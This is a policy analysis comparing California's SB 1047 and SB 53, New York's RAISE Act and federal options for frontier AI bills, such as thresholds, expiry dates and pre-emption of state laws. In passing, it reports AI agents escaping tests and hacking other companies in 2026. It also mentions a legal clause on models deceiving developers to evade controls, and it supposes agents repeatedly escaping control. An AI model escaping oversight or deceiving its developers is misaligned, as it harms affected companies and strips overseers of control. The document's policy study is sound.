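The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in the main duty. Compliance would have depended partly on whether a developer's precautions were good enough, but under SB 53 it depends mostly on whether the developer publishes a framework describing its precautions and follows it. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, and a developer can loosen its own as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

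The two bills also define incidents differently. SB 1047 covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a serious failure of a developer's controls. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other companies in 2026 injured nobody, so that clause probably wouldn't have covered them. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

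SB 53 also set much lower penalties than SB 1047. For a model that cost $500 million in computing to train, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report even if no harm or threat resulted.

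### Did Newsom change his mind, or did the bill change?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the first bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

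SB 53 doesn't fix the first problem. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so its main duties still apply only to large companies. According to the bill's findings, another law may be needed later to cover smaller developers. SB 53 doesn't separate risky uses from harmless ones either. Newsom may have cared less about which companies the bill covered because it required so little of them.

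SB 53 did more than the vetoed bill to meet Newsom's demand for evidence. After the veto, he set up an expert group on frontier AI, and SB 53 adopts key parts of its report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This let him sign a bill that followed his own advisers' recommendations.

The politics changed less between SB 1047 and SB 53 than they usually do between a failed federal bill and a successful one. Both California bills had the same sponsor and went to the same governor. The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), almost the same as for SB 1047. The new text is therefore a better explanation for the result than it would be if a hostile committee chair had also left.

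Other explanations are possible, though. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53, probably in part because the second bill was easier to accept. Congress had also spent the summer of 2025 arguing over whether to stop states from regulating AI. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. We can't know whether he would have signed SB 53's text in 2024.

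Wiener's SB 53 became law, but its content differs too much from SB 1047, his first frontier AI bill, to count as that bill passing. It omits SB 1047's reasonable-care duty, shutdown requirement and audits.

### New York's late amendments

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it in their next session. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

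The amendments replaced much of the bill with California's language, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The original bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, the same two tests as SB 1047. The final law uses California's tests instead. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weaker requirements to pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger ones.

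But the sponsors kept some rules that are stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also disclose their main owners. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature.

Copying a law that companies already had to follow seems to have made a deal easier to reach, and it left room for a few additions. The rest of the bargain would be harder to repeat in Washington. A president could sign a strong bill on a promise that Congress would soften it later, but the bill to soften it would need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither side could rely on the promise.

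### How good is the evidence for each choice?

In this table, "data" means a comparison of many bills, "cases" means a few legislative histories, and "argument" means reasoning that nobody has tested.

| Drafting choice | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More moderate demands | Data | Less protection |
| Narrower scope | Cases only | Some dangers left uncovered |
| Sections that can stand alone | Cases only | The hardest parts lose their allies |
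| Wording aimed at a particular committee | Argument only | The wrong agency may get the job |
| A federal ceiling on state laws | Cases only | States can't go further |
| Thresholds an agency can change | Argument only | Less certainty, and the agency may loosen them |
| Writing existing practice into law | Cases only | Little changes |
| An expiry date | Cases only | The law may lapse |
| References to research | Data, but only a correlation | Almost none |
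| Finished text kept ready | Cases only | The text goes out of date |

### Moderate is not the same as narrow

Crosson and colleagues found that moderate bills advance further and that effective lawmakers introduce bills that are farther from their own preferred policy. These members give up some of what they want for a better chance of passing something.

That finding concerns a bill's position on a left-right scale, not how many subjects it covers. A broad bill full of voluntary standards could be far more moderate than a narrow one that only bans training any model above a certain size. The evidence for narrow scope comes from the comparison of sixteen technology proposals, and most of the proposals that failed were also narrow.

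A narrow frontier AI bill might require only incident reports. Companies would find that easier to accept than a licensing system, and Congress would learn more about the problem from the reports. But the bill would not let the government stop the release of a model that a report showed to be dangerous. Narrowing a bill can also lose votes. When the House removed the duty of care from its children's online safety bill, the Senate sponsors rejected the result.

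### Sections that can travel alone

Many bills become law as part of other bills, so a sponsor has good reason to write sections that leaders can move into a larger bill. Such a section needs its own definitions and start date, and it shouldn't depend on an office that another section creates. No study has tested whether bills written this way become law more often.

SB 53 comes close to this design. Its whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of the state's labour code, with their own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The chapter uses a few terms from the main part of the law, but it would need little editing to pass as a separate bill.

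Repeating definitions risks making them inconsistent. In SB 53's whistleblower chapter, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident if it damages property, but in the chapter on incident reports, it counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Whether or not the drafters intended this, an employee could have a protected right to report a theft that the company has no duty to report.

The larger drawback of enacting a frontier AI bill's whistleblower protections and testing centre separately is political. The groups that wanted those parts would have less reason to fight for the rest, and legislators could claim to have dealt with AI. After the Equifax breach, for example, Congress gave consumers free credit freezes but never passed a national data-security standard.

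Sponsors can also add a provision that other groups want. The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have extended the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Business groups badly wanted that extension, but Senator Rand Paul was blocking it, so including it could have given the AI bill another opponent.

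### Choosing a committee with words

The House and Senate parliamentarians steer bills to committees mainly by subject. A sponsor can influence that choice by changing which agency does the work or which part of existing law the bill amends. Giving the testing programme to the Department of Homeland Security, for instance, would strengthen the homeland security committees' claim to the bill.

A friendly committee chair helps a bill a lot, but the data on chairs don't show that rewording a bill secures one. Rewording can also create work after the bill passes. The government's AI testing body is in the Commerce Department, so if a bill gave the testing to another agency to suit a committee, the government would have to move the testers or hire new ones.

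Each extra subject in a bill may also bring in another committee. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would probably interest the judiciary committees, which handle civil lawsuits. Sponsors who want to limit how many committees can block the bill might put liability in a separate one, but that would separate the rules from companies' main reason to follow them.

Sending a proposal through a different committee doesn't always get around a determined chair. In July 2025, senators put a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law into their intelligence bill and later added it to the defense bill. Opponents still blocked it, according to Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion About Authorities*.

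### A floor that still saves companies work

Companies tend to want a federal ceiling on state rules, and the spam and chemical laws show that including one can win their support. The drawback is serious if the federal rules turn out to be weak, because states can't make up for them with stricter rules.

California and New York have already written a partial alternative into their laws. California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer could then satisfy both governments by following the federal rule. New York's law has a similar provision.

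A federal sponsor could write incident-reporting rules to meet both states' tests. That would spare companies some duplicate work without overriding any state law. It wouldn't cover the published frameworks or protect companies from stricter laws in other states, so it is worth much less to them than a ceiling. No AI company is yet known to have changed its position because of such a provision.

### Who should set the threshold?

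A numerical threshold in a statute is easy for companies to plan around, but it may not stay useful for long. If developers could get the same abilities from half as much computing each year, a dangerous ability that first needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later, far below the threshold in SB 53.

A cost test can also fail, by exempting larger models as computing prices fall. SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could use twice as many operations without being subject to the bill. From 2027 an agency would have updated the limit on operations, but it couldn't have changed the cost test, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

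SB 53 gives agencies less power. California's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. This was an odd change, since Newsom had complained that rules needed to keep pace with technology. It may have reassured companies that an agency wouldn't suddenly expand the law. New York let its new office write further reporting rules, which shows that some agency discretion can survive industry pressure.

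Congress would have to grant that discretion clearly. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies when a statute is ambiguous, so a vague instruction to cover "advanced" models would invite lawsuits. As a compromise, Congress could put a starting number in the statute and let the agency change it within stated limits. The agency could still use that power to exempt models, particularly under a president who dislikes the law.

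### Turning company promises into duties

According to SB 53's findings, publishing safety frameworks was already standard practice among the major developers. The law made that practice compulsory, which gave those companies less to object to. A large developer now also risks a penalty if it breaks its own framework, and a competitor can't save money by publishing nothing.

The protection is limited by what companies were already willing to do. A federal bill that copied SB 53 would add even less for developers that already comply in California, though it would give the federal government its own enforcement power. Congress may also not see the bill as urgent, as happened with the Email Privacy Act.

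### What an expiry date buys

An expiry date can win votes from legislators who are unsure about a bill, because they know Congress will have to revisit it. In 2001 Congress put time limits on some of the Patriot Act's new surveillance powers to reassure members worried about civil liberties. It made most of those powers permanent in 2006. The sponsors of the 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic rifles also accepted a ten-year limit, and Congress hasn't restored the ban since it expired in 2004.

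Security agencies wanted to keep the surveillance powers and could lobby for them. Gun owners' groups wanted the rifle ban to end, and they only had to prevent a vote on renewing it. A law that puts duties on AI developers could end up in the same position as the rifle ban.

The 2015 cyber law shows that even a popular law can lapse. Its legal protections for companies expired on September 30, 2025. Congress renewed it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until February 3, 2026, when President Trump signed a renewal that ran until September 30, 2026 and covered the earlier gap, according to the legal briefing *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

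A stopgap funding bill then extended the cyber information-sharing law to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a proposal dated December 8, would extend the stopgap's funding to March 19, 2027. A funding extension like this could also carry another short renewal of the cyber law. The House defense bill contains a ten-year renewal, but the Senate's version doesn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

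Hardly anyone in this dispute wants the law to end. The administration supports a simple renewal, a House committee unanimously approved one with some changes, and 35 business groups asked for ten more years. But Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Without the expiry date, he would have had much less to bargain with.

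The practical damage seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", although uncertainty may have discouraged new participants. Daniel also wants the law updated for AI, with definitions that cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An expiry date is supposed to prompt that kind of review, but Daniel said the fight has distracted from other cybersecurity policy.

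Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats won 56 Senate seats in the November midterms, so Paul is due to lose the chair in January. That could make a long renewal easier. Maggie Hassan, the most senior Democrat staying on the committee, has cosponsored a ten-year renewal, according to Roll Call, though she isn't certain to become chair. Even so, the law will have spent more than a year on short extensions despite wide support.

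Whether an expiry date is worth it depends on how likely renewal is. Suppose a permanent bill has a 10% chance of passing, and a five-year limit would raise that to 15%. Over the ten years after the vote, the permanent bill provides an expected one year of protection, which is 10% of ten. If *r* is the chance of renewal for another five years, the limited bill provides:

0.15 × (5 + 5*r*)

This equals one year when *r* is one third. If a single renewal lasts for the rest of a 20-year period, the chance of renewal would have to be about 56%. So an expiry date looks better to a sponsor who cares mostly about the next few years, as many people worried about AI do.

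Sponsors can also choose which provisions expire. If only the safety duties expired, companies would keep the override of state laws and gain by blocking renewal of the duties. Letting only the override expire would instead make companies return to Congress and bargain for it again. The June draft limited its override to three years, but the July bill dropped that limit. Requiring a review of the law instead of an automatic end would be safer still, though it would probably win fewer votes.

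### References to research

A 2022 study linked research language in bills to progress out of committee. Adding references to research to a frontier AI bill would be easy and have almost no downside, but the study doesn't show that it would help.

Sponsors with experienced staff may be more likely both to cite research and to get bills through committee. A bill's subject also matters, since a health bill has more research to draw on than a bill to rename a post office. Some research language may also indicate that a bill only orders a study, which few people oppose. A better test would be to give drafting help to randomly chosen offices and check whether their bills got further than those of other offices.

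California's experience suggests that the content of the research matters more than whether a bill mentions it. The expert report gave Newsom a set of policies he was willing to sign, and adding the word "evidence" to SB 1047 would not have done that.

### Keeping a text ready

The oil spill and newborn screening laws both drew on text that members had worked on for years. SB 53 was similarly useful within months, when New York's negotiators needed a compromise and could copy its text. These cases support keeping a finished bill on hand, but nobody has counted the finished bills for which no opportunity came.

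The main drawback of keeping an AI bill ready is that its text needs regular updating. A two-year-old bill may use a threshold that no longer fits the dangerous models, and it might miss models that a company uses only internally. Sponsors would need to check the text against new incidents well before each Congress begins and agree in advance which parts they would give up, because leaders may have only a few days to choose a text in a crisis.

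### Can Congress strengthen a weak law later?

Critics of compromise argue that a bill trimmed until it passes may no longer address the danger. Suppose a strong bill has a 4% chance of passing and would prevent half of some future harm, while a trimmed version has a 20% chance but would prevent only a twentieth of it. The strong bill's expected benefit is 2% of the harm and the trimmed bill's is 1%, because trimming makes the bill five times as likely to pass but removes nine tenths of its effect.

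Supporters of compromise reply that a weak first law can be strengthened, and sometimes that happens quickly. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mostly funded research and helped state programmes, and Congress added binding national standards in 1970. But Congress took 40 years to fix the weak chemical safety law of 1976.

Congress is more likely to strengthen a first frontier AI law later if the law leaves states free to go further. State rules put pressure on the chemical industry to accept reform, and a weak federal law that blocked stricter state rules would remove that pressure from AI companies. The law also needs to require reports that tell legislators what is going wrong. California must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028, but neither state requires reports of most near misses. If a federal bill copied their definitions, a yearly report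 could be almost empty even if AI agents had repeatedly escaped control without injuring anyone, and Congress might conclude that the weak law was working.
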